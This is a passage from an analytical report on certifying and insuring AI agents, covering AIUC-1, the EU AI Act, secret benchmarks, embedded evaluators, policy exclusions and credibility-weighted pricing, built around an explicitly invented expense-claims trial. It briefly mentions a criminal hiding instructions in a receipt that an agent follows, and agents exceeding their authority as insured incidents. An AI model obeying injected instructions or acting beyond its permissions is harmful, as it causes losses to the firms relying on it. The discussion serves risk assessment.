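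After more than 900 tests, KPMG obtained a certificate in August for an agent that interviews the firm's staff about their expertise (KPMG, 2026). Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risk. That description fits AIUC-1 in general. Certification is relevant to premise 5 because it reduces the chance of some serious failures, but it provides almost no evidence that the agent is competent.

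### Who chooses and pays the certifier

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. A stricter test would mean fewer certificates and fewer policies to sell. The companies seeking certificates also decide which agent to submit and choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products and the ratings were often far too high.

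AIUC's founders reply that the insurance corrects the incentive, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. Rune Kvist, the chief executive, gives historical examples in Goldman's article. American insurers helped create the laboratories that test electrical appliances, and car insurers developed crash tests. AIUC's liability for losses is a real difference from rating agencies, which did not have to pay when bonds they had rated highly defaulted.

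AIUC's incentive to be strict depends on how much of the loss it bears. Goldman reports that AIUC already had insurance partners at its launch, and any loss they bear weakens that incentive. If AIUC earned only a flat commission on their policies, it would earn the same from a careless agent as from a careful one until the insurers noticed and changed the terms. A commission that fell after heavy claims would give AIUC more reason to be strict. Even an insurer that bore every loss would have little reason to test whether an agent is good at its job, because an agent that files half the claims it is given and hands back the rest is annoying but causes no insured loss.

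AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest in the submission. It also says that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement, and warns that relying on a few certifiers could create false confidence across an industry. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification. The two describe it as an independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. An established professional body could add some discipline, but this certification again covers business risk rather than success at the job.

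#### Independent verification organisations

Some American lawmakers want governments to license private certifiers for AI, known as independent verification organisations. The government would set the outcomes, and the certifiers would compete to check whether developers achieve them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several versions. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk. A California bill failed this session, Virginia has ordered a study, and Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five verifiers.

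A government could use this system to require measured performance, for instance by having verifiers test agents on real expense claims, but the current proposals mainly address safety and risk management. They share a weakness with AIUC-1, because developers would normally choose and pay the verifier.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects their accuracy. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories usually hired their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely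 to pass a plant falsely, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

Pollution audits in Gujarat were unusually bad, so the improvement might be smaller elsewhere. But the same changes would suit AI agent certification. Certification fees could go into a common fund, a registrar could assign the tester, and a second tester could repeat a random sample of the tests.

### Performance in public standards

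The EU's AI Act (2024) sets performance rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. Under Article 9, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance.

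The high-risk list includes evaluating workers but not filing expense claims, so an agent that files claims could come under these rules if the firm used its findings to judge employees' conduct.

The Act does not specify the appropriate level or require a comparison with people. A company selling software that sorts job applications could declare 90% agreement with its own recruiters, and a competitor could declare 85% agreement with later job performance. The competitor's product might be much better despite its lower figure. Publishing the metric at least lets a buyer see that the two numbers measure different things.

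Most providers of systems on the high-risk list can also assess those systems themselves, without an outside certifier. A certificate from an outside body lasts up to four or five years, depending on the kind of system. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing technical standards to fill in the Act's details, including one on accuracy and robustness. A provider that follows a standard the European Commission has formally recognised will be presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. These standards have to work for uses as different as exam marking and credit scoring, so they are more likely to prescribe how to choose and report a metric than to set one minimum score.

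The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 but have been delayed because the standards are late. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the 2026 amendments set new dates of 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until those dates, a firm cannot rely on these rules to make a provider publish accuracy figures.

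In the United States, NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. It focuses on security, how agents identify themselves, and how agents from different companies can work together. NIST also has a risk management framework, but it is guidance and doesn't offer certification. NIST's draft advice on benchmarks and its work on statistical uncertainty would help a certifier report a score properly, but NIST has not set the score an agent needs for any particular job.

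### What a performance certificate would contain

No existing scheme certifies how well an agent does a job, so the table drafts two certificates to show what one would need to include. One uses Claude Opus 5's 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified. The other uses the invented expense trial in which the agent made 66 errors in 1,500 claims and the clerks made 60, and assumes that the agent never paid the wrong person.

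| | Based on OSWorld-Verified | Based on the expense trial |
|---|---|---|
| System | Claude Opus 5, with its exact version, harness, tools, effort setting and step limit | The same details, plus the agent's permissions in the firm's portal |
| Tasks | 361 mostly short tasks on Ubuntu, with the date of the latest corrections | 1,500 randomly chosen conference travel claims, excluding fraud investigations |
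| Success rate | 83.4% (95% confidence interval 79% to 87%) | 95.6% (94.4% to 96.5%) |
| Severe errors | Not recorded | No payments to the wrong person; upper limit 0.2% |
| People compared | Computer science students new to the software, who scored 72.4% on the unrepaired tasks | The firm's clerks, who scored 96.0%; the agent's error rate is at most 1.8 points higher |
| Permitted uses | Short desktop tasks, if someone checks the results | Conference travel claims, if a clerk approves payments above $200 |
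| Expiry | When the benchmark's makers release a new version, or after six months | After six months |
| Void after | A change to the model, harness or tools | The same changes, or a new portal, country or kind of claim |

Both certificates would also have to state who ran the test, who paid for it and how many attempts the developer made before the one it submitted.

The OSWorld certificate is accurate, but it gives a firm little reason to trust the agent with money, because it compares the agent with students and nobody counted severe errors. The expense certificate is far more useful, but mainly to the firm that ran the trial. A company selling the agent to 500 firms could not afford to run a trial for each one, at about $36,000 per trial.

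It could instead have a certifier test the agent on claims pooled from many firms. The certificate would then have to report both the average result and how much results varied between firms. If firms' error rates averaged 4.4% with a standard deviation of 2 points, about one firm in six would have an error rate above 6.4%. A buyer could test 100 or 200 of its own claims to check that its error rate was not among the worst, which would be much cheaper than a full trial.

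Permitted uses need to be specific enough for a clerk to tell which tasks are covered. "Finance tasks" is too broad because it would cover both a taxi receipt and a company's tax return. The $200 limit should be part of the certificate because the agent's error rate was acceptable only with that limit in place. If the firm removes the limit, the certificate no longer covers the firm's use of the agent, even though the agent is the same.

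#### When a change voids the certificate

AIUC's submission lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a new model version, different instructions or safety settings, new tools or permissions, a new group of customers and a serious incident. AIUC generally prefers to retest only the parts that a change affects, if the company can show that the rest is unaffected.

A developer can easily show that some changes, such as raising a payment limit from $200 to $500, do not affect how the agent reads receipts. This is much harder to show for a new model, because the developer cannot point to the part that reads receipts and show that it is unchanged. Switching to a new model should therefore suspend the certificate until the agent has at least reprocessed a set of old claims and handled some new ones without doing noticeably worse.

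A percentage threshold for voiding a certificate should apply to the error rate, not the success rate. Suppose a certificate stayed valid unless the success rate fell by 10%, the size of change that AIUC-1 gives as an example for internal approval. An agent that started at 95.6% could fall to 86.0%. Its error rate would rise from 4.4% to 14.0%, and a firm with 10,000 claims a month would get about 1,400 wrong instead of 440.

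The firm also has to find out when something changes. Model developers sometimes update a model or its safety filters without changing the model's name, so even the company selling the agent may not notice. A contract can require notice of such changes. A public register could show whether each certificate is valid, restricted or suspended, so that buyers don't rely on an outdated one.

A certificate needs an expiry date even if the agent never changes, because the work changes. Airlines redesign their receipts and governments change tax rules. The six-month period in both drafts is a guess. A certifier could choose a better period after measuring how quickly the error rate on recent claims rises above the rate on the original ones.

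### Secret and refreshed tests

A certificate gives developers a strong reason to prepare for the test, so the test's tasks should be secret. Agents' Last Exam and NIST's new testing programme already work largely this way. Secrecy is hard to maintain because the agent has to see a task to attempt it. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer could record the task and train the next version on it. A certifier can forbid this by contract, but using each task only once with each developer is safer.

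Outsiders cannot check secret tests. People could report OSWorld's many faults because its tasks and graders were public. If a secret test were equally faulty, the certifier could go on issuing wrong verdicts for years. To help catch such faults, the certifier could let independent reviewers inspect the live tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and publish each set with its grades after retiring it.

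When a certifier replaces the tasks, the new set may be easier or harder than the old one. Examiners deal with this by giving some candidates both versions. Suppose a certifier runs one unchanged agent on 150 old tasks and 150 new ones, and it scores 80% and 76%. The new set looks 4 points harder, but the standard error of the difference is about 4.8 points, so the two sets could easily be equally hard. With 1,500 tasks in each set, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the certifier could adjust the pass mark with some confidence.

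Running several agents on both sets would help show whether the difficulty changed equally for all of them. If one agent scores 15 points lower on the new tasks while the others score about the same on both sets, its developer may have trained it on the old tasks. The certifier should check the records before accusing the developer, because the new tasks might simply include more of something that agent is bad at.

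Testing agents on a stream of real work avoids some of these difficulties. A certifier with access to a group of firms could use last month's claims, which did not exist when the developer trained the model. Establishing the correct answers would take longer, since some errors appear only when an employee complains or an auditor objects.

### Evaluators inside the developers

A tester who sees only the finished agent cannot learn what the developer left out, such as failed test runs or staff doubts. In 2026, two developers let outsiders look more closely.

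Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, the research nonprofit that measures time horizons, now have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to examiners who work inside a bank. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

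OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay a report.

METR had such access for an earlier review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed part of an Anthropic report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating AI research. According to the review, METR's reviewers saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version of the report, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each conclusion that relies on unpublished evidence, so that readers can tell which ones they have to take on trust.

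The bank comparison is only partly right. A bank examiner works for a regulator that has legal powers over the bank and can order it to change what it does, while METR's access comes from an agreement with the company it examines. Even a narrow redaction could remove the detail a reader most needs, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. When a developer replaces its models every two or three months, a report delayed that long may describe a model that customers have already stopped using.

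These evaluators mostly study whether models are dangerous, so their reports are unlikely to cover how well an agent files expense claims. But the same kind of access would be valuable for assessing performance. A firm buying an expense agent could ask the seller to let an auditor see every test run, including those the seller did not submit for the certificate. If the seller tried nine versions before one passed, the auditor would know to retest the passing version on new claims.

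## Insurance: putting a price on an agent's mistakes

An insurer has a financial reason to want good evidence about an agent because it pays for part of the damage if it misjudges the agent, whereas an outside evaluator can be wrong without losing money. In underwriting, the insurer assesses a risk and decides whether to cover it and at what price.

### What an underwriter needs to know

The price starts from the expected loss, scaled up to a year's work:

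expected yearly loss = tasks per year × loss-causing errors per task × average loss per error

Suppose an agent processes 120,000 expense claims a year for a firm and pays one in 1,000 wrongly, losing the firm $2,000 each time. The expected annual loss is 120 × $2,000, or $240,000. An insurer that plans to pay out 60% of its premiums and needs the rest for expenses, capital and profit would charge $400,000. The firm would do better to bear such predictable losses itself and insure only against rare mistakes that cost far more.

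Rare mistakes are the hardest to price from a test. If a trial of 1,500 claims finds no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.2%, or 240 severe errors a year at this firm. If each cost $100,000, the expected yearly loss could be anything from almost nothing to $24 million.

An insurer also has to know whether its customers will have losses at the same time. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed $21 million less than once in a thousand years. If every firm uses the same model and a single fault would hit them all, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year, but it has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion.

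| What the underwriter asks | What a 95% success rate contributes | Where better evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| How often do losses occur? | A rough idea of how often the agent fails, but not how many failures cost money | Tests that count loss-causing errors separately |
| How large are they? | Nothing | Past claims, payment limits, the agent's permissions |
| How much does the firm use the agent? | Nothing | Usage records |
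| Will losses arrive together? | Nothing | A list of which customers depend on which models |

Even as a measure of how often an agent fails, the success rate can make the wrong agent look safer, as it did when the expense agent with the higher rate made the costlier mistakes. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, recommends basing the price largely on what the agent has permission to do, such as move money or change records. The same model is a much larger risk when it controls a payment system than when it drafts reports for someone to check. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) similarly works out losses from the agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and what the customer stands to lose.

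The size of a loss is especially uncertain. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a report for the think tank CSIS, lists amounts from 812 Canadian dollars, over a refund that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic's settlement concerned pirated books, and a $25 million loss on the list came from fraudsters who used a deepfake to impersonate executives, so Allen seems wrong to attribute the whole range to AI confidently generating false content. An insurer that covered only expense agents would face a much narrower range, particularly if each agent had a payment limit.

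### Exclusions in standard policies

Most American businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which covers injuries, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, that they cause to other people. Verisk, which writes template wording for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. According to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence, one form removes cover for all three kinds of harm when they arise from generative AI, and another does the same for a firm's products and completed work.

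More than 60 insurance groups filed to adopt AI exclusions in 2026, and Allen reports that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed some of the broadest wording, which bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A firm could then lose its cover because the person suing it alleged that it used AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. But a filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG filed for one and says it has no current plans to use it.

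These exclusions matter more for some agents than others. If an agent gives a customer dangerous instructions for a gas heater, the firm may need to claim on its general liability policy. If an agent sends the firm's own money to the wrong person, that policy would not have paid even before 2026, because it covers only harm to others.

Many older policies don't mention AI, so a court may have to decide whether they cover its mistakes. Insurers call this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, led that report and sells an alternative. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* cites industry figures who consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. That is a reason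 to treat the estimate with caution, but insurers probably haven't priced these risks well. In a 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the London insurance market, respondents admitted that they collect little data on how customers use AI.

Allen also reproduces a table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of business policy, which marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. A firm usually needs only one policy to cover each risk, so this doesn't mean that insurers refuse 80% of AI risk. If exactly one policy fully covered each of the 14, the table would still mark 98 combinations as excluded. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, raises the more practical worry that insurers are narrowing each kind of policy separately, so a firm with several may find that none covers the whole loss.

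Cyber insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes, because it usually requires a security event such as a break-in. When an expense agent pays the wrong person, it is using permissions the firm gave it, so there may be no such event. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording for such cases.

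#### The CSIS proposals

Allen argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of American AI, and that most of them regulate by withdrawing coverage. For many businesses, Allen adds, being unable to insure an activity is almost the same as being forbidden to do it. That seems too strong for expense claims, since a firm can limit payments and bear the remaining losses itself. It is more plausible when a client's contract requires insurance or one mistake could bankrupt the firm.

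The report recommends four measures:

- a national database of AI incidents, so that insurers can estimate how often losses occur
- a federal and state working group to judge how broad exclusions should be, and to set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each kind of policy covers AI
- a government backstop for catastrophic losses, above what insurers and the AI industry can pay
- licences for independent organisations that verify AI systems

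Fathom, a nonprofit, paid for the report and also developed the idea of licensed verifiers, so it has a stake in the fourth recommendation. Lloyd's set a good precedent for the deadline by requiring its insurers, from 2019, to state whether each policy covered cyber losses. A similar rule for AI would probably lead to more exclusions at first, but a firm would at least learn about a gap in its coverage before it had a loss.

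Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars whom Allen cites, think fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. Existing policies pay some AI claims, and the two scholars expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. New products support their view, although the specialist policies in Allen's survey cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

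### Policies written for AI

The new policies differ both in what makes them pay and in what testing they require.

| Policy | What triggers payment | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbell AI Liability Insurance | An "AI Incident", such as an agent acting without a required approval | None mentioned in the announcement |
| AIUC | Covered losses, as the customer's policy defines them | AIUC-1 certificate, with outside tests every three months |
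| Armilla, with Lloyd's underwriters | Underperformance or errors that cause damage | Armilla assesses the model first |
| Munich Re's aiSure | Measured performance below an agreed level | Both sides agree a measure and a target |

Cowbell announced its AI liability policy in November 2026 and will sell it from 1 January 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists several kinds of AI Incident, including an agent exceeding its authority, exposing data, giving inaccurate output or drifting from its earlier behaviour. Cover may include money the firm cannot recover, the cost of correcting the agent's output, usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop, and claims by third parties.

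Whether an agent acted without approval should be easy to establish from its records. "Inaccurate output" is much broader. At a firm that processes 10,000 expense claims a month, an agent that gets 4.4% of them wrong would make 440 errors a month. The insurer would need a deductible, an amount the firm pays before the policy contributes, to avoid handling hundreds of trivial insurance claims. It would also need a way to distinguish this agent from one with a 1% error rate. Without a performance test, it would have to rely on weaker evidence, such as a questionnaire.

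AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover, but only to buyers with its AIUC-1 certificate. The certificate is little evidence of everyday accuracy, because AIUC-1 mainly tests how an agent responds to attacks and whether it has safeguards. Other insurers have narrower products. AXA XL adds generative AI cover to its cyber insurance, but Allen points out that it covers only companies that build or deploy their own models, not those that use someone else's service. A firm that rents an expense agent could not rely on it.

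One loss can also have several causes. If a criminal hides instructions in a receipt and the agent follows them, a cyber insurer may call the result an AI error while an AI insurer calls it a cyberattack. Vanguard AI, which Armilla sells with the insurer Chaucer, sets rules in advance for dividing such losses between the policies.

Insurers may pay for less than their advertised cover suggests. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 policies and exclusions, relying mostly on public descriptions. They warn that substantially fewer threats would be clearly covered if they counted only cover confirmed in the contracts themselves.

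### Cover that pays when a score falls

Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has sold aiSure since 2018. The insurer and customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for a particular use of AI, and the policy pays if the AI performs worse than that target. When Armilla launched similar cover in 2025, it told the Financial Times that the policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, though a single wrong answer would not be enough.

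The most direct use of a test score in insurance is a policy that pays when an agent's score falls below an agreed threshold. For example, an expense agent might file 95.6% of claims correctly in the original trial, and the insurer and the firm might set the threshold at 94%. An independent grader then checks 1,000 random claims each month. If the agent files 10,000 claims a month, a drop of one percentage point means 100 more faulty claims, which cost $200 each to correct. The policy therefore pays $20,000 for every point below the threshold, up to $200,000 a month. If the grader finds that 91% of the sample is correct, the firm receives $60,000.

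Part of the appeal is that the insurer can pay quickly, because nobody has to prove who was negligent or add up individual losses. But the sample has to be large enough that chance alone rarely triggers a payment. An agent that still files 95.6% correctly would score below 94% in less than 1% of monthly samples of 1,000, but in about 10% of samples of 200. With samples of 200, the insurer would have roughly a 70% chance of paying at least once in a year when the agent's accuracy hadn't changed.

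#### The choice of test

A payment that depends on a score may not match the customer's loss. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk, and Zhu identifies it as the main difficulty with performance cover. Suppose the expense agent's success rate drops to 91% because it has become more cautious and hands 460 more claims a month to clerks. At $6 each, this costs the firm $2,760, but the policy pays $60,000. In another month the success rate stays at 95.6%, but ten of the failures are wrong payments of $2,000 each, so the firm loses $20,000 and the policy pays nothing.

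A better policy would weight each error by its cost, or have a separate trigger for wrong payments. But wrong payments are so rare that a monthly sample would miss most of them, so the policy would have to count the ones the firm discovered. The insurer and customer would then be arguing about individual losses again.

A public benchmark would be a much worse basis for the policy. The agent's OSWorld score could fall because the benchmark's makers corrected a grader, even if the agent filed expense claims as well as before. The score could stay high if an airline changed its receipts and the agent began making mistakes, because OSWorld contains no airline receipts. The seller could also tune the agent to the public tasks, and the insurer would then pay nothing when the agent did worse at real ones.

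A fixed set of old expense claims avoids some of these problems, but it reveals only changes in the agent. A random sample of current claims also detects changes in the work, such as the new receipts. The insurer may not want to cover those, because the firm could cause them by sending the agent to a new country. The contract therefore has to define the work as well as the score. It should also require someone other than the firm to do the grading, since a firm that receives $20,000 for each lost point has a reason to grade harshly.

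### Combining tests with claims experience

A new agent has test results but no history of losses. After a year it has both, and they may disagree. Actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance prices, combine such evidence with a method called credibility, which treats the test result as if it were a certain amount of real experience:

combined rate = (k × test rate + n × observed rate) / (k + n)

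Here n is the number of tasks the agent has done in operation, and k is the weight given to the test result, measured in real tasks. Suppose testing suggests 2 loss-causing errors per 1,000 tasks, and the insurer gives that result the weight of 5,000 real tasks, so it counts as 10 errors. If the agent then makes 30 such errors in 10,000 tasks in operation, the combined estimate is 40 errors in 15,000 tasks, or about 2.7 per 1,000.

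The insurer's actuaries choose k, and it need not equal the number of tasks in the test. Ideally they would measure how much error rates at work differ among many agents with the same test result. In a simple version of the method, k is the average error rate divided by the variance of the agents' true error rates.

| Typical distance of the true rate from the tested 2 per 1,000 (standard deviation) | Weight of the test, in tasks | Combined estimate per 1,000 |
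|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 500 | 2.95 |
| 0.63 | 5,000 | 2.67 |
| 0.2 | 50,000 | 2.17 |

The weight therefore expresses as a number how well test results predict success in the job, which is the question behind premise 4 of the deployment argument. It also has a large effect on the price. At 120,000 tasks a year and $2,000 per error, moving from the lowest weight to the highest cuts the expected yearly loss by about $190,000. A customer whose agent did better in testing than at work would argue for a high weight, so the insurer and customer should agree on it before any losses occur.

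Few insurers probably have enough data on office agents to calculate k, so for now they set it largely by judgement. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) develops a more elaborate version for self-driving cars, with a measure of how similar driving conditions are, so that a company's record in one city can help price its cover in another. An insurer could likewise use an agent's record on expense claims in one industry to help price cover in another.

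Losses also take time to appear. An employee might not report an underpayment until four months later, so the count of errors in the first 10,000 tasks may rise from 30 to 35. Insurers normally add an allowance for late claims, but they estimate it from claims history, which does not yet exist for agents.

A model update makes the old record less relevant. Suppose the new version makes 5 errors in 5,000 test tasks, or 1 per 1,000. If the insurer discards the old record, it starts again at that rate. If it keeps the old record at a fifth of its weight, the 30 errors in 10,000 tasks count as 6 in 2,000. Adding the new test results gives 11 in 7,000, or about 1.6 per 1,000. The insurer could justify keeping more of the record if both versions made nearly the same mistakes on a set of old claims. Developers release new models every few months, so discarding the record after every update would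 leave the price depending almost entirely on tests.

### Claims as a human baseline

Insurance records can also show how agents compare with people. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, compared liability claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. The human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving.

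Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance, so Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The injury reduction is uncertain because it is based on only two claims, both still unresolved. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 99%, accounting only for chance variation in the number of Waymo's claims. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

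This baseline is far better than the one for OSWorld. It covers a very large number of people doing the actual job, counts the same costly event for people and Waymo's cars, and adjusts for where people drive. The comparison covers only past driving, and the human average includes bad drivers, but it is enough for an insurer to conclude that Waymo's cars were a much better risk per mile.

Office work has no equivalent. To build one for expense processing, insurers would need a shared unit of work, such as one expense claim processed, in place of the mile. They would have to pool records of losses caused by clerks at many firms and adjust for the kind of claim, since a taxi fare leaves less room for error than a trip to a conference abroad. They would also need the amount of each loss, because agents could make fewer mistakes than clerks but larger ones.

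Finding the mistakes would be the hardest part. A driver whose car is hit usually complains, and almost all American states require liability insurance, so an insurer hears about it. But an employee who is overpaid by $200 may say nothing. Firms seldom insure against a clerk's ordinary mistakes and may keep no record of them. An agent's actions are easier to search, so firms could find more of its errors even if it makes fewer. A fair comparison would require the same random checks of the agent's work and the clerk's.

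The amount of work needed for a comparison depends on how often the loss occurs. If clerks wrongly pay 1.2 claims per 1,000, about 22,000 claims would be expected to produce 26 losses, the same number as the human injury claims in the Waymo study. One large firm handles that many claims in just over two months. If only one task in a million leads to a lawsuit, the same comparison would take 26 million tasks. Insurers that cover lawyers and accountants for professional mistakes already have claims records, but those records are more useful for counting claims per professional than claims per task.

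### Whether insurers will enforce good measurement

Some people hope that insurance will make firms test their agents properly even where no law requires it. Their argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Firms will want insurance before they give agents risky work.
2. Insurers lose money when they misjudge an agent.
3. Insurers can measure agents well enough to tell good risks from bad.
4. Insurers will require such measurements and reward good results with lower prices.

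Therefore firms will test their agents properly in order to get affordable cover.

Anaesthesia offers some historical support beyond the electrical laboratories and crash tests that AIUC's founders cite. Trout and colleagues describe the Closed Claims Project, which used insurers' records of malpractice claims against American anaesthetists to find the causes of accidents and develop safer practices. Deaths fell sharply, and insurance became cheaper and easier to get.

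There is reasonable evidence for premise 1. In a 2025 survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, more than 90% of business insurance buyers wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Their answers don't commit them to paying, and a 10% increase might not cover the risk. But firms may have few other ways to recover their losses. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a firm that paid $40,000 in that period could generally recover no more than that from OpenAI if a faulty model cost it $1 million.

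Premise 2 holds only up to the policy's limit. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $1 million a year, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million bears only $50,000 of it, so it has little reason to pay for research into the largest disasters. Allen proposes that the government cover losses above those that insurers and an industry fund can bear. This would make compensation more certain, but it could give developers less reason to prevent such disasters, unless they still had to pay a large share of the losses.

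#### Scarce data and shared faults

The shortage of claims is a problem for premise 3. By the time an insurer has enough losses from one model to set a price, customers may have moved to another. Trout and colleagues accept this and propose using performance tests as "quasi-actuarial data" until better evidence exists. The combined estimate also uses tests this way, but it works well only if somebody has checked how closely test results match later losses. Otherwise, the insurer may set a precise price for an agent whose risk it hardly knows.

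The incident database that Allen recommends would help. It would follow an American aviation scheme that removes identifying details from reports and gives those who file them some protection from punishment. Reporting would be compulsory for severe incidents. But a list of incidents does not give an error rate. Fifty wrong payments could come from 10,000 tasks or from 10 million, so firms would also have to report how much they use their agents.

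Faults shared by many firms are harder for insurers to handle, because copies of a model tend to fail together. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Testing each customer's agent separately would not show how many customers one fault could affect. An insurer can limit how many of its customers depend on one supplier, but that limit has little to do with how well each firm tests its agent.

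Trout and colleagues also advise insurers to exclude losses they cannot yet insure, such as those from failures at the model's developer. This would protect the insurer but remove much of its incentive to examine the model. It would also leave the firm without cover for a fault it could neither see nor repair. The insurer and the firm might then disagree over whether the model or the firm's own instructions caused a misread receipt.

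#### Competition on price

The strongest evidence against premise 4 comes from cyber insurance. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which Allen discusses, found that cyber insurers mostly competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. The industry grew large without doing much to regulate its customers.

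The same could easily happen with agents. Suppose a $36,000 trial shows that a firm's expected losses are $50,000 a year instead of $80,000. If insurers pay out 60% of premiums in claims, the firm's annual premium falls from about $133,000 to $83,000, and the trial pays for itself within a year. For a firm a tenth the size, the saving is only $5,000 a year. A competitor could win customers by offering either firm the lower premium after a short questionnaire. If serious losses are rare, it might take years to discover that it was charging too little.

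Allen argues from the record of cyber insurance that standards, verification and shared data should be built before the AI market matures. Shared data would make careful pricing cheaper, and many firms could split the cost of a common test. Neither would stop an insurer from ignoring the test results to win business. Large insurers that share other insurers' losses could require the tests as a condition of their support, though they compete for business too.

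The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends another option, which is to make insurance compulsory for certain uses of AI. That would make premise 1 true, but it could make premise 4 less likely to hold, because a firm that buys insurance only to comply with the law may choose the cheapest policy with the fewest questions. A compulsory scheme would therefore have to specify the testing as well as the cover. For expense agents, it could require testing on a random sample of each customer's own claims, a separate count of wrong payments, and a new test when the model changes.
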